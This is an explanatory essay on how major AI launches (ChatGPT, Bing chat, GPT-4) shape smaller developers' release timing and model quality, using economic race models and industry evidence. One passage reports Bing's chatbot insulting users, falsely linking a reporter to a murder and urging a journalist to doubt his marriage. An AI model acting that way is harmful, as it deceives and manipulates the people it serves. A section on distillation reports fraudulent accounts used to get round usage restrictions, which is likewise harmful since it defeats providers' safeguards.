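# How Big AI Launches Affect When Smaller Developers Release Their Models, and How Good Those Models Are

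## The launches of ChatGPT, Bing chat and GPT-4, and the choices they left smaller developers

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. Many companies and university groups train these models, but only a few can afford to train the best ones. When one of those few releases a model that the whole industry talks about, every other developer has to decide what to do with the model it is still working on. It can rush the model out, keep improving it, adapt it to a narrower use, or abandon it and use somebody else's. People disagree about which of these a big launch encourages. The answer matters for the quality and safety of the models the public gets, since testing is easy to cut when a rival has just released a model.

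The best-known case is the run of launches between November 2022 and March 2023.

### From ChatGPT to GPT-4

OpenAI put ChatGPT online for free on 30 November 2022 because it wanted users' feedback, according to its launch post (OpenAI, 2022). The underlying model had finished training early that year, and OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible-sounding but nonsensical answers. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had recently presented a similar chatbot, Sparrow, which could also search the internet, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. Unlike Sparrow, ChatGPT was open to anyone with an account. Within two months it had 100 million monthly users, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history, according to *AI Spring?* (2023), a roundup from Stanford University's AI institute.

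Google went on "code red" over the threat to its search business. Microsoft, which had backed OpenAI since 2019 and had just agreed to invest another $10 billion, saw an opening. On 7 February 2023, the day after Google unveiled its own chatbot, Bard, Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly promoted the launch as a race and said he hoped Google would respond. "I want people to know that we made them dance," he told an interviewer (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*). Microsoft expected each percentage point of search share it gained to bring in another $2 billion of advertising (Dastin, 2023, *Microsoft packs Bing search engine, Edge browser with AI*).

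In its launch post, Microsoft (2023) described the model behind Bing only as a "next-generation" OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT. Officials would not tell reporters whether it was GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet announced. A week earlier, *ChatGPT is about to get even better* (Albergotti, 2023) had reported that Bing would get GPT-4 and called the model one of the most anticipated technology releases in years.

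Microsoft opened the chatbot to people on a waiting list, and within days some of them were posting very strange conversations. When an Associated Press reporter pressed the chatbot about its past mistakes, it compared the reporter to Hitler and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder, according to the agency's account in NBC DFW's *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*. It told Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* that it loved him and that he did not really love his spouse, according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023). *AI #1*, a commentary written that month, gives many examples, including a user who asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing and ended up in an argument about whether the year was 2022. Users also told the press that the chatbot had given wrong answers to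 financial calculations, as Prakash (2023) noted in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*.

Microsoft's first public response was fairly positive. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, the company reported that 71% of testers had given the answers a thumbs-up. It attributed the trouble to chats of 15 or more questions, although the Associated Press had met hostility after a handful. Microsoft then capped chats at five messages each and fifty a day. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the company did not regret the release, because laboratory testing can find only some problems.

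The transcripts don't settle whether Microsoft rushed Bing's release. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told NPR that a company which tries to anticipate every interaction may take so long that competitors undercut it, but he still thought Microsoft had released Bing irresponsibly. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom *AI #1* quotes at length, guessed from outside the company that Microsoft had put the chatbot together in a hurry to get it out before Google's. Some evidence points to a longer process. Jordi Ribas, who ran Bing, told Dastin that advances his team saw in the summer of 2022 had emboldened the company to go ahead, which puts the decision before ChatGPT's release. Microsoft had also turned down an earlier OpenAI model as too inaccurate for search. In an April document on Bing's safeguards, Microsoft (2023) stated that it had worked with GPT-4 for months before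 that model's public release. This evidence makes it unlikely that ChatGPT's success started the project, though Microsoft may still have rushed the final stretch.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 to paying ChatGPT subscribers and to software developers on a waiting list. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while the older GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI had spent six months on alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour to what people want from it. It described the training data only broadly, as a mixture of publicly available and licensed material. In its technical report, OpenAI withheld the model's size and details of how it built the dataset, citing competition as one reason, as Stanford HAI pointed out. GeekWire reported that Microsoft confirmed the same afternoon that Bing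 had been running an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks, as many had assumed.

### What else came out that week

Several other developers announced models or services on the same Tuesday as GPT-4. Anthropic, a startup founded by former OpenAI employees, offered its chatbot Claude and a cheaper version, Claude Instant, to businesses by invitation. Google announced the PaLM API, which let programmers at other companies use its language models. Huffman and Woodward (2023), in *PaLM API & MakerSuite*, presented it as an easy and safe way to experiment. Google also put out Med-PaLM 2, a medical model. In Beijing, Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI opened ChatGLM, a chatbot for Chinese and English, and released a small version, ChatGLM-6B, as an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Two days later, the Chinese search company Baidu unveiled its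 Ernie Bot.

These announcements do not appear to have been rushed out in answer to GPT-4. According to VentureBeat, Google had briefed reporters the day before and made its announcement in the morning, before OpenAI's surprise release. At most, Google was reacting to a rumour, since remarks by a Microsoft manager in Germany had led people to expect GPT-4 that week. Anthropic had already spent some months testing Claude with partners such as Notion and Quora, according to its *Introducing Claude* (2023).

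The ChatGLM group is the most instructive case because its members wrote their own history. *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) traces the work to late 2021, when they set out to build a model to match OpenAI's GPT-3. For a long time, their schedule depended more on equipment than on rivals. They first tried to train the model in January 2022 on a small batch of sponsored graphics chips, and hardware failures and software bugs delayed them many times, according to the project page at Tsinghua University. ChatGPT's release "further motivated" them to train their model on human feedback, and their chatbot was online three and a half months later. It came out on the same day as GPT-4, so they were reacting to ChatGPT rather than GPT-4.

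Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, came closest to admitting haste. He conceded that Ernie Bot was not perfect yet, and Dao Insights' *Baidu stock shares drop following ERNIE chatbot release* quotes him as adding, "we need to launch it today because we have huge demand". But even Li cited demand and did not mention GPT-4, and investors had known about the project since February. Launching in the same week as GPT-4 therefore does not prove that a developer was reacting to it. Pressure from ChatGPT could have led to the same timing, as could coincidence. Evidence of a reaction would have to show that a developer moved a date or changed a plan.

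### Who counts as smaller, and how far behind

A leading developer is a company whose released models are the best publicly available at a given date. A smaller developer is a company or group that trains and releases models with much less money, computing power or public attention than the leaders of its time. Google in February 2023 fits neither description, because it was far richer than OpenAI but behind it in what the public could use. Its conduct that winter is evidence of how a very large company behaves when it is behind, and only indirect evidence about smaller developers.

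The first definition covers only released models, so the public state of the art is the best performance among models that outsiders can use. Laboratories often have better models that they haven't released. OpenAI says it spent six months aligning GPT-4, which means the work began in about September 2022. By that account, GPT-4 already existed in some form when the weaker ChatGPT surprised the public.

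The measured quality gap between a developer's model and the public state of the art is the difference on tests, in points or in months of lag. The perceived quality gap is the difference that users, buyers and investors believe exists, and it can be very different from the measured one. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored at opposite ends of the scale on the bar exam, yet OpenAI conceded that the distinction between them "can be subtle" in casual conversation. Bing's testers chatted with GPT-4 for five weeks while outsiders argued about which model it was.

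Zeng and colleagues report that the March 2023 version of ChatGLM-6B scored 25.2 on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. That is about what one would get by guessing among four options. They list GPT-4 at 86.4. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap between the developers, since ChatGLM-6B was the group's small model and not its best. Still, in slides from later that year, Dong (2023) wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shown the group's own research to be a generation behind. By mid-2024 the group's newest model, GLM-4, scored 83.3, which nearly closed the gap with GPT-4, though the leading developers had released newer models by then.

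A developer's standing can rise or fall. Baidu was an early mover in China in March 2023, but when it made Ernie Bot free in February 2025, Fortune (2025) described its early lead as under threat from fierce competition. Anthropic was an invitation-only newcomer with a few partners in March 2023, and by September 2026 it was one of the leaders. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) lists its Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as current models. A claim about how "smaller developers" behave therefore needs a date, because the same company may be a smaller developer in one year and a leader three years later, or the reverse.

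### The four responses, and what is at stake in them

After a big launch, a smaller developer can release sooner, as Baidu did with a product its chief executive called imperfect, or it can wait and improve its model. Microsoft is too large to count as a smaller developer, but it is an example of waiting. It had a working system with the earlier OpenAI model, judged it too unreliable to put into Bing, and held it back for more than a year.

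Smaller developers could also move to a niche. The ChatGLM group designed its 6-billion-parameter model to run on consumer graphics cards, which nobody could do with GPT-4, and to serve Chinese speakers as well as English ones. Another option was to stop training large models and build on other companies' models. Quora's chatbot service Poe offered both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Snap built its product on ChatGPT. Neither company had been a serious rival in training, so these examples show only that this option was available and fairly comfortable, not that any developer had yet been forced to take it. Developers could also take a middle course and adapt a released model. Stanford researchers published a cheap recipe for turning Meta's LLaMA into a model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models.

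Which of these choices looks best depends on what a developer gains from a release. The obvious gain is users, who also provide feedback. Albergotti argued that this feedback compounds, because every query and thumbs-down helps improve the product, so whoever opens to the public first improves faster. A release can also attract attention without a huge budget. ChatGLM-6B drew far more attention than its makers expected, and the group's open models passed 10 million downloads in 2023. A good release should also help with hiring, though that is hard to document. *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM* (Zhang, 2023) reports that Zhipu had over 400 employees later that year, but how many joined because of ChatGLM is unknown.

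Investors put large sums into AI startups after ChatGPT launched. Stanford HAI counted $350 million for Adept, $200 million for Character AI and $300 million from Google for Anthropic. Anthropic got that money before it had offered Claude to the wider market, so a leader's launch can evidently make investors keen on its rivals whether or not those rivals have released anything. A company with new funding also has less reason to rush a release.

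A poor release is expensive. A factual error in a promotional video for Bard's debut wiped more than $100 billion off the market value of Google's parent, Alphabet. Baidu's shares had gained 15% in February on the news that it was working on a rival to ChatGPT. The South China Morning Post reported that they closed down 6.4% on the day Baidu showed Ernie Bot in recorded clips instead of a live demonstration, in contrast to the excitement over GPT-4 just before. Those falls reflect investors' disappointment and are weak evidence of the models' quality. Journalists who tried Ernie Bot found that it produced good Chinese and some factual errors, according to Reuters' *China's Baidu reveals more capabilities of AI-powered chatbot Ernie*. People were finding roughly the same mix of fluency and errors in every chatbot that spring.

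A launch that gets worldwide attention may still achieve less than its makers hoped. Eight months after Nadella's remark about dancing, Fortune (2023) still described Bing as a bit player in search.

So the benefit of moving early is uncertain, the harm from moving badly can be large, and both vary widely between developers. A group whose model is almost as good as the new one is in a different position from a group that has just learned it is a generation behind. Which of the four responses does a big launch make more likely, and for which developers?

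## The case that a big launch makes smaller developers release sooner

OpenAI itself expected that GPT-4 might make other developers hurry. A short passage in the *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model, discusses what OpenAI called acceleration risk. This is the danger that a launch sets off a race, and that racing lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and brings forward the arrival of more powerful AI. OpenAI gave this risk as one reason it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before launching GPT-4, which had finished training in August 2022.

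OpenAI also recruited forecasters, chosen for their records in forecasting competitions, and asked them how changing GPT-4's launch date, its publicity and the way the company sold access would affect the risk. They predicted that several changes would slow the race, including waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI wrote that its recent launches, presumably ChatGPT's above all, had led it to doubt that quiet publicity does much good when a product gives ordinary people a new ability. It gave no reason for not waiting the extra six months.

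OpenAI also considered how GPT-4 would affect international stability, and concluded that the most likely effect was higher demand for competitors' products in other countries. This is more specific than predicting that everybody will race, and it applies well to smaller developers. People abroad see what the new chatbot can do, but some can't get it or would rather not depend on an American company, so they look for a local one. Baidu said it launched an imperfect Ernie Bot because of customer demand, which fits this prediction.

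It is hard to know how much to trust these forecasts. OpenAI called its method experimental and published neither the indicators the forecasters used nor the size of the effects they predicted. But a company gains little by announcing that its new product may make its whole industry less careful, so the admission is more believable than most of what companies publish on launch day.

Critics outside OpenAI were blunter. Later in March 2023 more than a thousand people, including OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking for a six-month moratorium, the same length as the extra delay the forecasters had considered. The signatories, as quoted by the investor's research site Contrary Research, described AI laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) noted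 that the letter was not far from OpenAI's own position, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently admitted to being "a little bit scared" of the technology. That November, Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy-research organisation in New York, told a journalist that the push to retain dominance had become "a race to the bottom". The resulting article said that ChatGPT had probably pushed others to deploy their models, and gave Google's Bard as its example.

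By 2026 the leading labs were making a similar complaint about themselves. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that executives and researchers increasingly thought they could not safely slow the race on their own, and wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

Most of this testimony concerns very large companies. West was talking about firms defending a dominant position, which small developers don't have. If a big launch also makes small developers release sooner, they must have different reasons.

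### Pre-emption

The reason economists have worked out in most detail is pre-emption, or losing the reward of a release because a rival releases first. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2013) models this mathematically for academic scientists. It begins with Charles Darwin, who wanted to publish a complete account of evolution by natural selection and was still working on it in 1858, when he received a parcel from the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace. Darwin realised that Wallace was about to publish first, so he decided to publish a sketch of about a dozen pages.

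In the model, each of two researchers has a breakthrough at a random moment and tells nobody. The idea becomes more valuable the longer the researcher works on it, up to a point after which further delay does more harm than good. Whoever publishes first gets a reward that depends on how long the idea has matured, and the other gets nothing. Neither knows whether the other has had a breakthrough, so each extra month of work improves the idea but also raises the chance that the other publishes first.

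The same choice faces a developer with a working model. Its maturation time is the time it spends improving and testing the model before release. Suppose that the model's value after t months of this work is √t, so that it improves quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Suppose also that the monthly risk of pre-emption is h. The chance that no rival has released by month t is then e^(−ht), and the developer wants to choose the t that makes

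√t · e^(−ht)

as large as possible. At month t, the value is growing at a proportional rate of 1/(2t) a month, while the chance of still being first is shrinking at a rate of h. Waiting pays as long as 1/(2t) is bigger than h. The best moment to release is when the two are equal, which gives t = 1/(2h).

| Monthly risk of pre-emption | Release month | Value at release | Chance of being first | Expected value |
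|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 (the best choice) | 3.16 | 61% | 1.92 |
| 0.10 | 10 (the old plan) | 3.16 | 37% | 1.16 |
| 0.10 | 5 (the new best choice) | 2.24 | 61% | 1.36 |

If the risk doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, the best release date moves from month 10 to month 5, and the model's value at release falls by 29%. The developer is right to hurry, because keeping the old date would leave it even worse off. But releasing earlier only keeps its chance of being first at 61%, the same as before the risk rose.

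Bobtcheff and colleagues derive the same rule when rivals' breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate. A researcher should wait until the idea's proportional growth has fallen to that rate. In one of their examples, a researcher with no competitors would let an idea mature for nearly 14 years, while one with a single competitor, who takes a year on average to have a breakthrough, would publish after about 11 months. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for AI or science, but they show how sharply a little competition can cut maturation time when the winner takes the entire reward.

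A launch can raise h in more than one way, including by attracting new rivals. It shows other companies that a product is possible and that people want it, and some of them start building one. In the model, a developer's risk of pre-emption is proportional to its number of rivals. If one rival creates a monthly risk of 0.05, a second, equally fast rival raises it to 0.10, which is the change in the example.

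A launch may also show that the leader is faster than expected. Bobtcheff and colleagues study a contest between a "hare", who has breakthroughs often, and a "tortoise", who has them less often. The hare can let an idea mature because the tortoise is unlikely to have anything ready. The tortoise is at greater risk of being beaten to publication, so it publishes sooner after each breakthrough. If the hare becomes faster still, the tortoise publishes even earlier and its work gets worse. This may force the hare to publish earlier too.

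This prediction fits smaller developers most closely, and the economists' evidence for it is suggestive but mixed. They cite research on American mathematicians after 1992, when many highly skilled Soviet mathematicians arrived in the field. The Americans whose work overlapped most with the newcomers' went on to write papers that attracted fewer citations, as the model predicts for tortoises. They also published far fewer papers. The model predicts that people will publish sooner, so it doesn't explain this drop very well.

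In the model, some uncertainty about rivals protects quality. If two researchers had breakthroughs at the same moment and both knew it, each would try to publish just before the other, and both would end up publishing immediately, without developing the idea further. Working on the idea is worthwhile only because each researcher is unsure whether a competitor exists. A launch week full of announcements and rumours may therefore speed up releases partly by showing developers how many others are nearly ready. The rumours may also be wrong. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the risk of miscalculation will grow as companies and governments compete to deploy more capable systems, and a developer that overestimates its rivals will cut its testing unnecessarily.

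### Investors' money

A successful launch can also affect other developers' schedules by attracting investment. ChatGPT set off what Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called "a frenzy of AI-related investment", and Stanford HAI reported in March 2023 that people were calling it a "gold rush". Adept, Anthropic and Character AI raised the largest sums, but other companies received money too. Perplexity, which was building an AI search engine, raised $25 million. Salesforce's investment arm launched a $250 million fund and invested in several companies at once, including Anthropic, Cohere and You.com. These amounts were much smaller than Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, but they were enough to keep many rivals in business.

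Only part of this money came because of ChatGPT's success. Stability AI, which developed the image generator Stable Diffusion, raised $101 million in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Investors were already interested in AI that produces text and pictures, and ChatGPT greatly increased their interest.

The model of pre-emption suggests that a richer market does not by itself make developers release sooner. If every release becomes twice as valuable, the developer in the example maximises 2√t · e^(−ht) instead of √t · e^(−ht), and the best month is still month 5. Being first is worth more, but so is a well-finished product, and the two effects cancel out. The best release date depends on how fast the value grows with further work, compared with the risk of losing it.

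The funding rush can still bring release dates forward in other ways. New money creates new rivals, which raises the risk that existing developers will be pre-empted. Investors may also prefer a company that has a product they can try. The boom might also end, and a startup that expects investors to lose interest within a year has to show them something before then. This has the same effect on the calculation as a rival who might release first, because each month of waiting carries some chance that the reward will be gone.

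The first of these routes is the easiest to believe because the money did reach several competing companies at once. The preference for finished products is less certain because Google had backed Anthropic before most people could try Claude.

### Visible flaws in famous products

After Bing's chatbot insulted users in public, Microsoft said it didn't regret the release. If one of the world's richest companies can release a chatbot whose misbehavior makes front-page news, correct it within days and carry on, a smaller developer could expect people to be less shocked when its own chatbot makes things up. On this view, a leader's flawed launch reduces the embarrassment other developers can expect, which unintentionally lowers the standard for releasing a model.

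OpenAI's definition of acceleration risk includes the "diffusion of bad norms", which covers something like this, though OpenAI did not explain how the norms would spread or mention Bing. West had a similar worry, that products were appearing before anyone fully understood how they behave or how people might misuse them. Neither OpenAI nor West showed that a particular developer had looked at Bing and decided that its own model was now good enough.

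The effect may not have been large. Baidu showed Ernie Bot a month after Bing's troubles, and its shares still fell that day. Microsoft also had plenty of income from products other than Bing, whereas a startup whose only product is ridiculed may not get another chance.

GPT-4 probably had the opposite effect, too. OpenAI reported that it responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. On OpenAI's internal tests for invented facts, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on general questions and 29 points higher on tasks that required sticking to information the user supplied. A chatbot as unreliable as GPT-3.5 was normal in February 2023 but looked dated by April. A leader's launch can therefore make flaws more or less forgivable, depending on how well the leader's own product behaves, and the winter of 2023 had one launch of each kind.

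### Learning from the new leader

A launch also lets every competitor start learning from the new model through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This can save much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. The developer needs access to the stronger model, which outsiders usually don't get until it is released.

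Alpaca, released in March 2023, was an early example. Stanford researchers made it cheaply by training the smallest version of LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, on text generated by one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models.

Three years later, distillation had become a matter of business and national rivalry. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy the abilities of its Claude models. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. TechInformed noted that all three laboratories ranked among the top 15 on the performance leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and that none had yet responded in public.

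Other American companies had similar complaints. According to Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*, OpenAI told US lawmakers in a memo that DeepSeek had trained competing systems on the outputs of American models. Someone also allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to find out how it worked so well.

The dispute is largely about permission. Anthropic called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", and laboratories routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objected that its rivals had broken its terms of service and got round its restrictions on which countries could use Claude. Fortune (2026) treated the line between the rivals' conduct and "industry standard practice" as an open question. However, a model trained on a rival's answers gets the same head start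 whether or not the rival agreed, so the outcome of the dispute makes little difference to how quickly followers catch up.

Developers can learn from a launch without distilling the new model, and one that releases soon afterwards may not have copied anything. Early in 2026, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released GLM-5 within a week of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and many people on social media called it a cut-price alternative. Fast Company Middle East noted that there was no suggestion that GLM-5 had borrowed anything from Opus. Other developers soon undercut Z.ai in turn by downloading GLM-5, compressing it, and releasing a version that could run without an internet connection.

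Shayne Longpre, a doctoral researcher at MIT who studies AI policy, told the magazine that open-weight models were about three to six months behind the best closed ones. Longpre attributed closed models' shrinking lead to a change in how models improve. Training a new model from scratch takes a long time, but much of the recent progress came from training existing models further or letting them reason for longer before they answer. Companies could release such improvements every week or two, like ordinary software updates.

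All this raises the risk of pre-emption, because a launch that every follower can learn from will bring several of them to a releasable model at about the same time. But the launch can also give a developer a reason to wait. Bobtcheff and colleagues distinguish between getting better at having ideas and getting better at developing them. When researchers have breakthroughs more often, they publish earlier for fear of being pre-empted, but they hold on to their ideas for longer when each month of development adds more.

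In the worked example, suppose that learning from the leader makes a model's value grow in proportion to t instead of √t. The developer then maximises t · e^(−ht), and the best release date is 1/h. With a monthly risk of 0.10, that is month 10, so the improvement in learning cancels the whole effect of the doubled risk. Whether distillation makes a developer release sooner therefore depends on whether it mostly helps more developers reach a working model or helps each of them keep improving the one it has. Alpaca looks like the first case, since it turned a model that any researcher could get into a usable assistant at low cost. The steady stream of small updates that Longpre describes involves some of both.

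### Having something to release, and something to win

All of these arguments depend on the follower having a model close to ready. In the economists' model, nobody can publish before having a breakthrough, however frightened they are. Similarly, a developer that has nothing working when it hears about GPT-4 may want to hurry, but it can only start a long project sooner. The ChatGLM group could answer ChatGPT within months only because it had begun work on the underlying model in 2021. Z.ai must also have had GLM-5 nearly finished when Opus 4.6 came out, since a week is far too short to build such a model. Opus may have affected the last few days of GLM-5's schedule, but hardly more.

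This limitation probably mattered more in 2023 than it does now. When a new version meant training a new model, most small developers had nothing they could release early at any given moment. If Longpre is right that companies can issue improved variants every week or two, then a developer that already has a good model nearly always has something it could release early under pressure from a rival's launch.

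The harder problem is that once GPT-4 was out, no smaller developer could still be first with a model of that quality. Bobtcheff and colleagues (2017) call the contest a "priority race", in which the loser gets nothing. Taken literally, this would mean that a developer beaten by GPT-4 had no reason to hurry, or to release at all. The theory applies to followers only if we assume that a second race begins when the first one ends. The new prize might be the first good open-weight model, the first good chatbot in Chinese, or the cheapest acceptable substitute for the leader's product. Followers also have to worry that the leader's next launch could make their unfinished models look old before anyone has used them.

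Such prizes exist, but they are seldom all or nothing. People can use several chatbots, and a company may switch supplier when a better model comes along. Even a modest reward for coming second changes the best release date in the worked example. Suppose the monthly risk has doubled to 0.10, and a developer whose rival gets there first can still release on its planned date and collect a fifth of what its model would otherwise have earned. Keeping the old plan of releasing in month 10 then has an expected value of 1.56, slightly more than the 1.53 from releasing in month 5. If the developer would collect less than about 17%, releasing in month 5 is still better.

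So the argument for hurrying depends heavily on how much value a good model loses if another smaller developer releases first, which nobody can learn from a launch announcement. It could lose most of its value where the products are nearly identical and customers stay with whatever they tried first, but very little where it is clearly better than the earlier model or serves people the earlier one didn't.

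Fear of pre-emption can also affect a developer's decision to start a project. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models a research race in which each attempt takes time to produce a result and investors risk losing to a competitor. In this model, investment falls for a while, stops, and then resumes, and the pauses disappear only if results come quickly enough. Training a large model from scratch involves a long wait, while tuning a finished one does not. A rival's launch could therefore hurry a developer whose model is nearly ready, but lead one that would have to start from scratch to delay investing.

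## The case that a wide quality gap makes them wait, specialise or leave

A developer has little reason to hurry to release a model that nobody will want. If a small company had planned to launch a chatbot in April 2023, the release of GPT-4 that March would have made the chatbot look poor by comparison. The company would then have had more reason to wait, find a niche or build on somebody else's model. If most small developers react like this, fewer of them will release models after a big launch, and those that do will take longer.

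### Why a small lead can end a race

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) asked when a firm that is behind in research should carry on. In their simplest model, two firms pursue the same discovery, and only the first to make it earns anything. A firm's chance of success in any month rises with the time it has already spent working. Research is profitable for one firm on its own, but if both carry on to the end, both can expect to lose money. If one firm starts slightly earlier, perhaps by a day, the other gives up at once.

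The firm that is a day behind gives up at once, despite having almost as good a chance of making the discovery, because research in the model loses money at first and becomes worthwhile only when a firm has enough experience. If both firms kept going, the leader would be the first to reach the point where it can expect to profit from carrying on even against a competitor. After that it would never quit, and the follower, still facing a loss, would have to. The follower can foresee this on the first day, so it doesn't pay for months of research that will end in withdrawal. It might get lucky and make the discovery before then, but the chance is too small to justify the cost.

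The argument works only if the follower can never get ahead in experience. Fudenberg and colleagues call such overtaking leapfrogging and describe two ways it can happen. Research may come in stages, so that a follower who makes a lucky early breakthrough jumps past a more experienced rival. Or the firms may learn about each other's progress only after a delay, which lets a follower catch up before the leader notices.

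They work out the version with a delay in detail. In each period a firm can rest, take one step towards the discovery, or sprint and take two. A sprint costs more than twice as much as a single step, so a firm with no competition would always walk. When the finish is fairly close, the firms behave like this:

| Follower's position | What the follower does | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Sprints | Sprints |
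| One step behind | Sometimes quits, sometimes sprints | Sometimes walks, sometimes sprints |
| Two or more steps behind | Quits | Walks |

Suppose the prize is worth 10, a single step costs 1, a sprint costs 3, and the leader is one step from the finish. If a follower one step behind the leader sprints and the leader walks, they tie, and each has an even chance of the prize. The model predicts that the leader will walk 60% of the time, so the follower's sprint is worth 0.6 × 5 − 3 = 0. The follower therefore does equally well by sprinting or quitting, and the model predicts that it will quit 60% of the time. A follower two steps behind the leader can't tie. In a longer race it could sprint until it was only one step behind, but its expected gain from there would also be zero, so it wouldn't recover the cost of the sprint. A bigger prize doesn't help a follower this far back.

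A famous launch can matter here because smaller developers learn from it how far behind they are. A developer that believes it is a few months behind can sensibly keep working, until GPT-4 comes out and it discovers that it is a generation behind. In the model, a smaller lead is enough to make a follower quit when firms learn about each other's progress faster. The scores OpenAI published for GPT-4 would have had more of this effect than its secrecy about how it built GPT-4, because rivals could see from the scores how far they had to go.

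Yet the ChatGLM group carried on after finding out that it was a generation behind, and so did many others. This is probably because the model, like the pre-emption model, assumes that the loser gets nothing, whereas buyers of AI have supported several developers at once. The model fits narrower contests better, such as the race to build the best open-weight model, where most of the attention goes to the leader. Even there, developers that are behind can overtake the leader when somebody finds a new way to train models. So the paper explains well why a developer might quit when it is far behind and has no prospect of overtaking, but it is a poor basis for predicting that small developers in general will quit.

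### Arriving later with something better

Followers can also take longer and release a better product. In *Better Late Than Early*, Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1995) modelled two firms that can each bring a new technology to market once. They showed that one firm may enter early with a low-quality product while the other keeps developing the technology and later sells a high-quality one, in which case the later firm makes more profit.

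The late firm lets its rival have the early customers and earns its money from people who will pay for something better. Unlike the researchers in a pre-emption race, it isn't trying to be first, so it doesn't lose its profit by hurrying. Dutta and colleagues also found that established firms may well be the ones that release early, although people often expect them to be slow. A leading developer that releases a rough product while a smaller one is still refining its own would fit this pattern.

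This result is less reassuring for a small AI developer because each firm in the model enters only once. The early firm is stuck with its low-quality product, so the late one can be sure of passing it. OpenAI, however, could keep improving on the version of GPT-4 that it released in March 2023. A developer that spends a year making a model better than today's leader may find that the leader has spent the year doing the same with far more computing power. Waiting to be better works if the follower improves faster than the leader, or if it can be better at something the leader neglects. For example, a Chinese developer could hope to beat GPT-4 at Chinese much sooner than at everything.

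### Evidence from British industry

The best evidence on whether competitors who are far behind give up comes from British manufacturing. Aghion, Blundell and colleagues (2009), in *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity*, studied how existing businesses responded when technologically advanced foreign firms opened new factories in their industry. They expected businesses close to the world's best technology to try harder, because they could hope to survive the newcomer by innovating, and businesses far behind to try less, because they had little hope whatever they did. This tendency to reduce effort when far behind because winning looks unlikely is called the discouragement effect.

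Their main data cover 5,161 British-owned establishments in 180 industries between 1987 and 1993. They measured how advanced an industry was by comparing its output per worker with that of the same industry in the United States. About a fifth of the observations were less than 3.5% behind the US industry, and another fifth were at least 50% behind. They measured foreign entry as the share of an industry's workers employed at the entrants' new sites.

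Foreign firms may avoid industries where local firms are about to improve, so a simple comparison of industries would confuse the effects of entry with its causes. Aghion and colleagues addressed this by using policy changes that made entry easier in some industries than in others, including the European Single Market, the Thatcher government's privatisations, and decisions by the competition authorities. These reforms changed the number of foreign entrants for reasons less closely tied to how local firms were performing.

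The results matched the theory. They calculated the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in foreign entry, which is half a percentage point of an industry's employment. Growth in output per worker at existing establishments would rise by 2 percentage points in industries near the American frontier and by 0.7 points in those at the middle distance, but would fall by 0.6 points in those far behind. These effects are substantial, because average growth in the sample was about 1% a year.

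Productivity can also rise because local firms copy the newcomers, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at patents, using a separate set of 174 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange. They found the same pattern, which suggests that firms near the frontier were inventing more. New factories opened by British firms had no detectable effect on other firms. The economists think this is because most domestic newcomers were too small and not advanced enough to threaten them. If AI works similarly, a launch by a leading developer should change what other developers do, but a launch by a struggling startup shouldn't.

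This is strong evidence that distance matters, and it suggests that both sides of the disagreement about big launches could be right. Developers who are nearly level could speed up while those who are far behind slow down. But a factory opening differs from a product launch, and the industries that were far behind were behind as a whole, whereas a small AI company is behind other companies in its own industry. Aghion and colleagues found stronger effects among establishments that were likely to lead their industries than among the rest, so we learn least from the study about those that lagged within their industries.

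The study also measured effort and its results, but had no data on release dates. A discouraged developer might shelve its model, or it might just as easily stop improving the model and release it as it is, because more work no longer seems worth paying for. Discouragement therefore predicts worse models more clearly than later releases.

### How attention and the gap set the date

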